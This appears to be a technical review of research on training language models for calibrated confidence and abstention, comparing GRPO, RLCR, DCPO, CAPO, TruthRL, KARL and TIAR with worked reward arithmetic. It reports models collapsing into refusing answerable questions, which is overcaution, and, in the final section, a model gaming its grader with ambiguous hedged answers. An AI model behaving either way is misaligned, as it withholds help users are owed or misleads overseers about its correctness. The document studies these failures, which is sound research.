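### Supervised training and reinforcement learning on decisions

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to pick from a fixed list, such as labeling a prompt safe or unsafe. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the correct choice directly. In reinforcement learning, it reasoned first and GRPO rewarded correct choices. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the token stating its choice, so the prompt didn't have to ask for a number.

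The comparison between GRPO and supervised training covered three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. GRPO was more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about three points on average, but supervised training gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the largest model reached 83.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.15 after GRPO, and 81.3% with an ECE of 0.06 after supervised training.

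The difference in accuracy between the two methods can't show how much adding a calibration objective would reduce accuracy, because the methods differ in more than their treatment of confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues expected GRPO to be more accurate because its models reason before they choose, while the supervised models answer immediately.

Reasoning also changes what the token's probability measures. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different choice. The model switched to that choice more than 92% of the time, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The reasoning settles the choice before the model names it, so the probability mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be right.

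Yaldiz and colleagues then added a calibration term to GRPO, a test that comes closer to measuring interference. The term pushed the probability of a right choice towards 1 and, when the choice was wrong, pushed the probabilities of all the options towards equality. Ordinary GRPO still trained the reasoning. Compared with GRPO alone, ECE fell in all 12 cases, from an average of 0.133 to 0.085. Accuracy rose in eight cases and fell in four, with an average gain of 0.3 points. The only losses above half a point were on CommonsenseQA, where the four-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points and the largest model lost 1.4.

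Both versions reason before choosing and neither outputs a number, so different prompts can't explain the result. But the calibration term corrects only part of the overconfidence, even in theory. Suppose there are two options and the model is right 80% of the time. The term pulls the probability towards 1 in 80% of cases and towards 0.5 in the rest, so the best value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Under a proper scoring rule, it would be 0.8. The small effect on accuracy therefore comes from a partial correction, and a stronger one might reduce accuracy more.

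### Models, tasks and training runs

The models in these four papers have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and all but one belong to the Qwen family. The tasks are short factual questions, math, programming and multiple-choice decisions, all with answers that a program or another model can check. None of these comparisons covers long-form writing or tasks in which a model takes a series of actions.

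The main accuracy tables give one figure for each setting and don't show how much it varies across repeated training runs. The tests are also too small to detect a minor loss of accuracy. HotpotQA's test had 1,000 questions, but it takes about 20,000 for a one-point difference between two models to reach two standard errors, if each model answers about half the questions correctly and their errors are independent.

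## Why can accuracy fall under a sound calibration reward?

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right, so maximizing the reward doesn't require giving up any accuracy. But this result describes the best possible model, and training approaches that model in small, noisy steps and usually stops before reaching it. Accuracy can fall during training if the calibration reward weakens the incentive to be right or makes the updates noisier. Ma and colleagues claim that calibration pushes an overconfident model away from accuracy, but their proof omits a term that reverses the conclusion.

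### A weaker incentive on hard questions

At confidence q, RLCR gives 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The gap is 2q, whereas under the plain correctness reward it is always 1.

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.80 |

RLCR shifts the incentive from hard questions to easy ones. A model that is right with probability p, and states p as its confidence, has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Improving from 10% to 20% on a hard question adds only 0.03, while improving from 80% to 90% on an easy one adds 0.17. The plain reward adds 0.10 in both cases. Going from 0% to 100% adds 1 under either reward, so the best possible model is the same, but a short training run may make less progress on the hard questions. This fits Ma and colleagues'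 results, in which Qwen3-8B lost most of its accuracy on problems it usually got wrong.

The Brier score causes the shift. At 10% confidence, it subtracts 0.81 from the reward for a right answer and 0.01 from the reward for a wrong one, so the advantage of being right falls from 1 point to 0.2. A developer could compensate by giving correctness more weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) treats rewards of this kind as a pair of functions of confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If a right answer earns w points before the Brier score is subtracted, the gap between the two functions at confidence q is w − 1 + 2q. With w = 2, the gap at 10% confidence would be 1.2. Honest confidence would still be optimal, because the correctness reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If w is below 1, the gap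 is negative at low confidence, so wrong answers receive more reward than right ones. RLCR's weight of 1 is the smallest that avoids this.

### When normalization restores the incentive

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the smaller gap between rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the advantages for groups of responses that earn only two different rewards. If a fraction ρ of the responses earns the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the advantage of the rest is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)). Neither formula depends on the size of the gap.

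He and colleagues studied rewards for abstention in which the penalty for a wrong answer depends on how reliable the user wants the model to be. They found that most groups contained only one or two different reward values, and that a model trained with the division behaved almost identically whatever reliability the user requested. Their method leaves out the division and also rescales the rewards. With it, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%.

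Under RLCR, the rewards in a group take at most two values if every response states the same confidence. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question, one right and seven wrong, all at 10% confidence. With the division, the right response has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38, exactly as under the plain reward. Now suppose that one of the wrong responses states 60% instead:

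| Response | Advantage if all state 10% | Advantage if one wrong response states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The right response | +2.65 | +1.55 |
| Six wrong responses at 10% | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| The remaining wrong response | −0.38 | −2.34 |

Six wrong responses now have a positive advantage because the seventh was so overconfident. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training slightly reinforces the bad reasoning in all six. The right response's advantage is still the highest, but it has shrunk by more than a third.

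When all eight responses are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group under the plain reward. Under RLCR, if seven responses state 10% confidence and one states 20%, the rewards differ by only 0.03, but the division turns this into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. Training then strongly discourages all the reasoning in the 20% response, although its answer was no more wrong than the others. If confidence is unrelated to the quality of the reasoning, these errors average out over many groups and only add noise. But if promising approaches make the model more confident, training could systematically discourage them whenever they fail.

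In practice, confidence varies between responses to the same question. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses to each question and found noticeably more variation in confidence among them than among 16 uncertainty analyses of the same answer.

The two teams' results fit this account better than they fit the smaller gap alone. Damani and colleagues left out the division, so the smaller gap affected their training directly, yet accuracy hardly fell. HotpotQA is a weak test, though, since a model that states 62% confidence has a gap of 1.24. Ma and colleagues' formula includes the division, which restores the overall scale but magnifies small differences in confidence, and they measured larger losses in accuracy. The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, because when Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.7% with the plain reward and 61.8%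 with RLCR. But the teams also used different tasks and group sizes. A direct test would train RLCR on the same hard problems with and without the division.

### The claimed conflict between gradients

Ma and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy differently. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves the objective fastest. If the gradients of two objectives have a negative inner product, a small step along one gradient makes the other objective worse. They claim that the gradients of accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product whenever a model is overconfident.

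Their argument concerns responses to a single question. R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence of one response. The average of R is the accuracy r, and the average of φ is the mean confidence c. The calibration objective is to minimize a loss ℓ(c, r) that grows as confidence rises further above accuracy. They assume that the model is overconfident (c > r) and that right responses tend to have higher confidence, so the covariance of R and φ is positive. The proof has three steps:

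1. If we measure a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities (the Fisher metric), the inner product of the gradients of r and c is Cov(R, φ).
2. The gradient of the calibration objective is −∂ℓ/∂c times the gradient of c.
3. The inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is therefore −∂ℓ/∂c × Cov(R, φ), which is negative.

The error is in step 2. The appendix defines the calibration objective as a function of both the model's confidence and its accuracy, and both change during training. The proof differentiates only with respect to confidence, as if accuracy were fixed.

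Including the missing term reverses the result for squared loss, ℓ = (c − r)², which meets all the conditions in the appendix. The calibration gradient becomes −2(c − r) times the difference between the gradients of c and r, and its inner product with the accuracy gradient is

2(c − r)(Var R − Cov(R, φ)).

Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, Cov(R, φ) can't exceed Var R. The expression is therefore never negative when c exceeds r, and the proposition is false as stated.

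For example, suppose a model is right half the time and states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Then c is 0.9, r is 0.5, Var R is 0.25 and Cov(R, φ) is 0.025. With a fixed target, the inner product is −2 × 0.4 × 0.025 = −0.02, because reinforcing the right responses raises mean confidence slightly, moving it further from 0.5. With a moving target, the inner product is 2 × 0.4 × 0.225 = +0.18, because the same step raises accuracy much more than confidence, which shrinks the gap between them.

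Step 1 is also an idealization. It holds exactly if training can adjust the probability of each response independently, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. The corrected formula is therefore only a guide to what happens in a real model.

Some training methods use a fixed target. The developer measures the accuracy of a group of responses, treats it as a constant, and rewards each whole response for stating a confidence close to it. If the model is overconfident, its less confident responses receive higher rewards. Those responses are more often wrong, so the reward tends to lower accuracy.

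RLCR doesn't work this way, because it compares each response's confidence with that response's own outcome. If every response states confidence q, the Brier score alone favors right answers over wrong ones by 2q − 1. This is positive above 50% confidence and negative below it, whether or not the model is overconfident. If a model states 90% on everything, the calibration and correctness rewards both favor right answers. If it states 10%, the Brier score favors wrong answers, but the correctness reward outweighs it, so right answers still score 0.2 higher. The accuracy losses that Ma and colleagues measured with RLCR therefore need an explanation other than their proposition.

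### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), applies the two rewards to different parts of the response:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number.
2. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into advantages.
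3. The confidence earns minus its distance from a target. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome. GRPO's formula turns these rewards into a second set of advantages.
4. A mask applies the first set of advantages only to the reasoning and answer tokens and the second set only to the confidence tokens.

If two of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.25, so the confidence target is 0.625 for the right responses and 0.125 for the wrong ones. A wrong response that states 60% gets a low reward for its confidence, but the mask stops this reward from changing the advantage of its reasoning. This removes the problem in the table of eight responses above.

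Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a single outcome and about 0.18 for the average of eight outcomes.

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Its average on the five math tests was within half a point of GRPO's for all three models they trained. Across three programming tests, DCPO averaged 51.5% and GRPO averaged 51.4%.

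Removing the separation from DCPO while keeping the rest of the method lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on math from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised its ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. Both accuracy and calibration got worse, so the coupled version was not simply trading one for the other. But coupling doesn't always produce such poor calibration. RLCR also applies one combined reward to the whole response, and its ECE was 0.139, so some of the damage may come from combining DCPO's particular rewards.

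The confidence reward is itself flawed because it uses the plain distance instead of the squared distance, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a question and can't tell which of its responses are right. The targets are 0.65 for right responses and 0.15 for wrong ones, and because most responses are wrong, the model does best by always stating 15%. If it were right 70% of the time, it would do best by always stating 85%. Ma and colleagues' theorem that decoupled training leads to accurate confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

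### The parameters are still shared

The mask controls which tokens receive each advantage, but both sets of updates change the same parameters. Training the confidence tokens can therefore still change how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues' own results hint at this. They varied the weight on the group's accuracy in the confidence target, with the remaining weight on the response's own outcome:

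| Weight on group accuracy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The reasoning reward and the mask were the same in every row, but accuracy varied by 2.4 points. If the mask had fully isolated the reasoning, changing the confidence target would not have affected accuracy beyond chance. Differences this small could still be due to chance.

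The size of the updates supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues report that it fluctuated sharply in RLCR and in the version of DCPO with no weight on group accuracy, but much less in standard DCPO. Both versions of DCPO have the mask, so standard DCPO's steadier updates must come from its less noisy target.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar mask and got a less favorable result. They started from a model already trained with RLVR and applied a calibration reward only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 62.0%, close to RLCR's 62.1%, but its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. On unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 56.2% for RLCR. They suggest that training accuracy and calibration together may help the model learn both, or that the RLVR model was a poor starting point. Since DCPO trains both from the beginning,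 this experiment doesn't test it directly.

A stricter separation uses separate parameters to estimate confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains the language model with ordinary GRPO and trains a small second network to predict whether each response is right. The second network takes the language model's internal state as input and learns from the responses already generated and checked during GRPO. Training it never changes the language model, so it can't affect the model's accuracy.

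On five math tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 9.9 points lower with RLCR and 5.0 points lower with DCPO than with this method. The second network also had the best average ECE (0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO). Because the method leaves GRPO unchanged, the 5.0-point gap is effectively a gap between DCPO and GRPO, which contradicts Ma and colleagues' finding that the two were equally accurate.

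Part of the gap may come from the prompt. When Ni and colleagues asked their GRPO model to state its confidence, its accuracy on AIME24 fell from 47.3% to 43.0%. Like Ma and colleagues, they were comparing rival methods with their own. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that masking alone reliably prevents interference. The second network also has practical drawbacks, since it needs access to the model's internal state and does not improve the confidence that the model itself states.

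### Rewarding the right ranking

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) change the advantage instead of adding a score for stated confidence. Their method, CAPO, measures confidence by perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote. It aims to give right responses lower perplexity than wrong responses to the same question. They measure success by the share of right–wrong pairs in the correct order, averaged over questions. This is a form of AUROC that compares responses within a question instead of across the whole test.

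Wang and colleagues show that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation already increases the average log probability of right responses relative to wrong ones. But it gives every right response in a group the same advantage, even if the model already ranks that response above the wrong ones. It can therefore keep widening the gap within pairs that are already in the correct order without fixing the others. Their proof shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, which is weaker than their conclusion that it inevitably misaligns training with calibration. The proof doesn't show that GRPO must make the ranking worse, and the decline they observed during training is an experimental result.

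CAPO pairs each right response in a group with each wrong one, and gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong response has the higher average log probability per token. The weight is 1 / (1 + exp(t/τ)), where t is the right response's average minus the wrong one's, and τ is a constant set to 0.5 for the paper's larger model. With that τ, the weight is 0.73 when t is −0.5 and 0.27 when t is +0.5. A right response's advantage is the sum of its weights over all the wrong responses in the group, and a wrong response's advantage is minus the sum of its weights over all the right ones.

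CAPO's incentive is nearly the opposite of RLCR's. RLCR gives a right answer less credit when the model has low confidence in it, while CAPO reinforces it more. Raising the probability of that response improves both accuracy and the ranking, so the two goals need not conflict.

CAPO also discards some responses that could mislead training. It uses the original model's perplexity to identify right responses that are very improbable, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that are very probable, which may contain a small slip in otherwise good reasoning. Without this filter, accuracy stagnated or fell. Adding the filter alone to GRPO didn't improve the ranking.

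Wang and colleagues tested CAPO on six sets of math problems, using versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On AIME25, the share of correctly ordered pairs was 0.78 under CAPO and 0.63 under GRPO for the smaller model, and 0.79 and 0.54 for the larger one. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. Wang and colleagues also combined 16 responses to each AIME problem by adding up the probabilities behind each answer. With this method, CAPO scored 25.33% and GRPO 20.33% with the smaller model, and 38.33% and 33.33% with the larger. Each difference equals three of the 60 problems.

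These results show that accuracy and a useful kind of confidence can improve together, but CAPO solves an easier problem than RLCR. Perplexity isn't a probability of being right, so Wang and colleagues don't report ECE, and the model isn't trained to give users a confidence such as 60%. They compare CAPO with GRPO and four other training methods, but not with RLCR or DCPO.

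## Does rewarding humility make a model indecisive?

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" makes it answer less often. This helps when the model would have answered wrongly, but makes it indecisive when it would have answered correctly. Most experiments produce some of both effects, and in the worst cases the model stops answering altogether.

### What the ternary reward achieves

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two chat models with GRPO and the ternary reward (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). The models were trained on factual questions from the CRAG collection and tested on questions from CRAG and three similar collections. The table shows average results when the models also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer. The plain reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score.

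| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ternary reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The ternary reward raised Llama's accuracy by 6.7 points over the untrained model. Compared with the plain reward, it lowered accuracy by 7.8 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen, but it also lowered the rate of wrong answers by 28.9 and 35.5 points. Each model therefore avoided more than three wrong answers for every right one it lost.

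The abstentions tended to fall on questions the model would have gotten wrong. If the Llama model trained with the plain reward had declined 37% of questions at random, it would have lost about 19 points of accuracy instead of 8. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the plain-reward model answered nearly all of them wrong.

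### How large should the reward for abstaining be?

When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average. An abstention reward of a is therefore worth more than answering when p is below (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama on CRAG:

| Abstention reward | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
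|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by a further 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. About 63% of the answers lost in the second step were right, which is between the break-even points of 50% and 75%, so the model had become about as cautious as it needed to be to maximize its reward.

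*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper response in a smaller model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and IBM's Granite-3.3-2B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" to the four options.

| Abstention reward | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
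| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is much too large to be sampling noise, but Qwen's drop in accuracy from 55.7% to 48.0% could be.

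The absence of abstentions at an abstention reward of −0.5 is expected. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so even a model that knows nothing gains nothing by abstaining.

Abstaining was also more worthwhile for Granite than for Qwen. Before training, and without the extra option, Granite got 46.8% of questions right, so answering every question would give it an average reward of about −0.06. Qwen got 67.5% right, which would give it an average of 0.35.

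Granite's complete silence when the reward for abstaining was 0.3 is harder to justify. When that reward was 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, which is above the 65% needed to break even at 0.3. If it had kept answering those questions, it would have earned 0.32 per question at the higher reward, compared with 0.30 for total silence. A model that is useless because it answers nothing therefore scores almost as well as one that answers a fifth of the questions.

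Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice questions "without severe accuracy degradation". This may be true of Qwen, but Granite's accuracy fell to 15% and then to zero within that range.

On open-ended math problems, Granite had the opposite difficulty. It abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training. After reinforcement learning, it never abstained, and it got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong. GRPO can reinforce only the responses a model produces, so an abstention reward has no effect if the model never abstains.

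To give the model examples of abstaining, the researchers first trained it to imitate answers, 30% of which they had randomly replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, its share of right answers was 31 points lower and its share of wrong answers only 8 points lower. The researchers report that wrong answers halved for a loss of about 10 points of accuracy, but they are comparing it with the untrained model. The random replacements are a plausible cause of the lost right answers, because they train a model to abstain regardless of whether it can answer correctly. The two runs also used different abstention rewards, but the reward was lower in the run with more abstentions.

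### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe how a ternary reward can push a model into silence early in training. Among the groups of responses that teach a model when to abstain, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Suppose a group has seven wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at 0. GRPO calculates the advantages as follows:

1. The mean reward is −7/8 = −0.875.
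2. The abstention is 0.875 above the mean, and each wrong answer is 0.125 below it.
3. The standard deviation is √((0.875² + 7 × 0.125²)/8) = 0.331.
4. The abstention's advantage is 0.875/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.331 = −0.38.

Because the group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them, so any abstention reward above −1 gives the same advantages. Lowering the reward to discourage abstention therefore has no effect in these groups as long as it stays above −1.

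The size of the abstention reward still matters in groups that also contain a right answer. In a group with one right answer, six wrong answers and one abstention rewarded at 0, the right answer has an advantage of 2.33 and the abstention has an advantage of 0.90. If the abstention reward were −0.5, the abstention's advantage would fall to 0.28.

It is reasonable to encourage abstention on questions the model always gets wrong, but the model also starts to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer, because the same parameters produce all its answers. Suppose 20% of its attempts at a question are right. If it always attempts an answer, a group of eight responses has an 83% chance of including a right one. That chance falls to 34% if the model abstains three quarters of the time, and to 8% if it abstains 95% of the time. When all eight responses are abstentions, they receive equal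 rewards and the model learns nothing from the group.

When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the ternary reward, accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on everything.

A bad answer checker can also push a model towards abstaining. Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule, and the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A rule could have this effect if it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Suppose answers marked right earn +1 and answers marked wrong earn −1. If a model is right 60% of the time but the rule recognises only half of its right answers, answering earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than abstaining.

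### Why the usual safeguard may fail

Training runs often include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, known as a KL penalty. Since the original model answers nearly everything, the penalty should discourage excessive abstention. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the penalty can fail just when the developer needs it.

If a model answers with probability a, a small training step changes its tendency to answer in proportion to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. It multiplies both the effect of the reward and the pull back towards the original model, so both shrink as a approaches 0. Meanwhile, the average reward keeps rising, so the training curve looks like progress. A model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time earns −0.4 per question, while one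 that never answers earns 0.

In their analysis, the collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the model can abstain, and different questions share the parameters that control whether the model answers. They prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse. The proofs cover simplified models, and Che and colleagues say their main result does not cover an ordinary transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, which are closer to practice, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, so the collapse may be less permanent than Gao and colleagues suggest when they call it irreversible.

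Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when answers are rare. In a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in these groups training favors answering whenever that likelihood is above 50%. The ordinary ternary reward already has a threshold of 50%, so the problem arises only with larger penalties.

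As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose training the model to always answer and state its confidence, rewarding correct answers and scoring the confidence with a proper scoring rule. After training, the developer withholds low-confidence answers. This is essentially RLCR with a cutoff, and in their experiments it improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together. The method avoids the abstention trap because the model never abstains during training, but it could still reduce accuracy, as Ma and colleagues found with RLCR on hard math.

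### KARL: learn to answer first

Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but change when the model earns a reward for it. If at least one of the eight responses to a question is right, right answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training then has two stages:

1. Half of the questions use this reward, and the other half use the plain reward, under which wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0. On the plain-reward questions, a group without a right answer has no effect, which weakens the early push towards silence.
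2. All the questions use the new reward, so the model learns to abstain on those it still can't answer.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, and tested it without retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% |
| Plain reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56% |
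| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% |
| KARL without its second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 62% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% |

KARL answered 7.8 percentage points more questions correctly than the model trained with the ternary reward, partly because it attempted more of them. Sending a random 24% of the questions to the plain-reward model and the rest to the ternary one would give the same abstention rate as KARL, with 40.1% of questions answered correctly and 19.3% incorrectly. KARL gets 2.6 points more right and 2.6 points fewer wrong than this mixture, so about a third of its gain in accuracy comes from choosing better which questions to answer.

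The ternary reward also did worse in Gao and colleagues' experiment than in *TruthRL*. Without retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' ternary model got 43.8% of Natural Questions right, compared with 43.9% for the untrained model, and 30.9% wrong. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, while Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and had the model answer without reasoning first. How much a ternary reward suppresses answers therefore depends a good deal on the training setup.

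The caution also spread to other tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the ternary model trained on Natural Questions abstained 28.1% of the time, and its accuracy was 10.9 points lower than before training. KARL abstained 11.3% of the time and lost 1.8 points.

Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces wrong answers without sacrificing accuracy. This is true compared with the untrained model, but accuracy is 13.6 points lower with KARL than with the plain reward. KARL also leads to more wrong answers than the ternary reward.

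The test for whether the model knows an answer is crude. If one response in eight is right, abstaining is penalized as heavily as a wrong answer, even though the model is usually wrong on that question. With smaller groups, the test more often treats a question as unknown when the model can sometimes answer it. If 20% of attempts are right, all the responses in a group of eight will be wrong 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a group of four. When Gao and colleagues reduced the group size from eight to four, abstention rose to 56.8% and accuracy fell to 32.2%.

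KARL also needs a suitable mix of training questions. When the untrained model could already answer about 90% of them correctly, training hardly taught it to abstain, and 51.0% of its answers on the test were wrong. If the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this.

### TIAR: change the reward with difficulty

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continuously adjust the reward for abstaining according to p̂, the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. They argue that abstaining should earn 1 − 2p̂, which is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds.

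Putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward causes interference because, on a hard question, it raises the group's mean reward and so lowers the advantage of any right answer. In testing, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward, and the quality of abstention barely improved. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages from the ternary reward first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ only to the advantages of abstentions.

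This protects the signal for right answers, but it doesn't remove the abstention trap. In the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, p̂ is 0, so the abstention's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.65. The ternary reward already favors abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true. TIAR's correction always pushes in the same direction as the ternary reward, so it strengthens the existing effect. The reported training lasted only 20 steps, too short to tell whether a longer run would collapse.

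The measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues used AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets with questions that a model should decline, such as those with false premises or missing information. Their main score combines how often the model's abstentions were justified with how often it abstained when it should have. TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, but if the two were equally good, TIAR would do at least that well by chance more than a third of the time. Average accuracy was almost unchanged, at 72.6% compared with 72.7%. Pan and colleagues claim the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but in the detailed results for Llama, TIAR comes first on one of the six representative datasets and ties for first on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

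So TIAR seems to lose little accuracy, but there is little evidence that it improves abstention. KARL has a clearer effect on both, but it loses more right answers.

### Do deployed models abstain too much?

Outside tests suggest that commercial models from 2025 were more often too ready to answer than indecisive. Wei and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on their four question sets. On average, o3 got 66.7% right and 32.7% wrong, and abstained on less than 1%. GPT-5 got 65.1% right and 28.3% wrong, and abstained on about 7%. On the hardest set, o3 got 49% wrong and abstained on 1%.

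Pan and colleagues tested three newer models on FreshQA, which includes questions that a model can't answer reliably from old training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73.2% of the questions that called for it, GPT-5.2 on 35.7% and Gemini 3 on 19.6%. The models that abstained more were less accurate on the questions with reference answers, scoring 63.6%, 70.5% and 81.8% respectively. The abstention percentages are consistent with a sample of only 56 questions, which would make small differences unreliable, but the differences here are large.

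Gemini 3's willingness to abstain varied with the type of question. On questions that left out necessary information, it abstained in 96.1% of the cases that called for it, and 98.0% of its abstentions were justified. A single overall abstention rate would hide this difference. These tests also don't reveal how the developers rewarded abstention, so they can't show whether a humility reward caused any of the behavior.

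### Hedged wording

A model can also express humility by hedging, for example with "It was probably 1858, though some sources suggest 1866". A hedged answer gives the user more information than an abstention, but it is harder to score. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model graded each response as right, wrong or an abstention, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous answers. The grading model could count such an answer as right if it included the correct fact and as an abstention otherwise, so the model being trained avoided the penalty for being wrong.

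Under the ternary reward, this loophole makes hedging the best policy however much the model knows:

| Chance of being right | Direct answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

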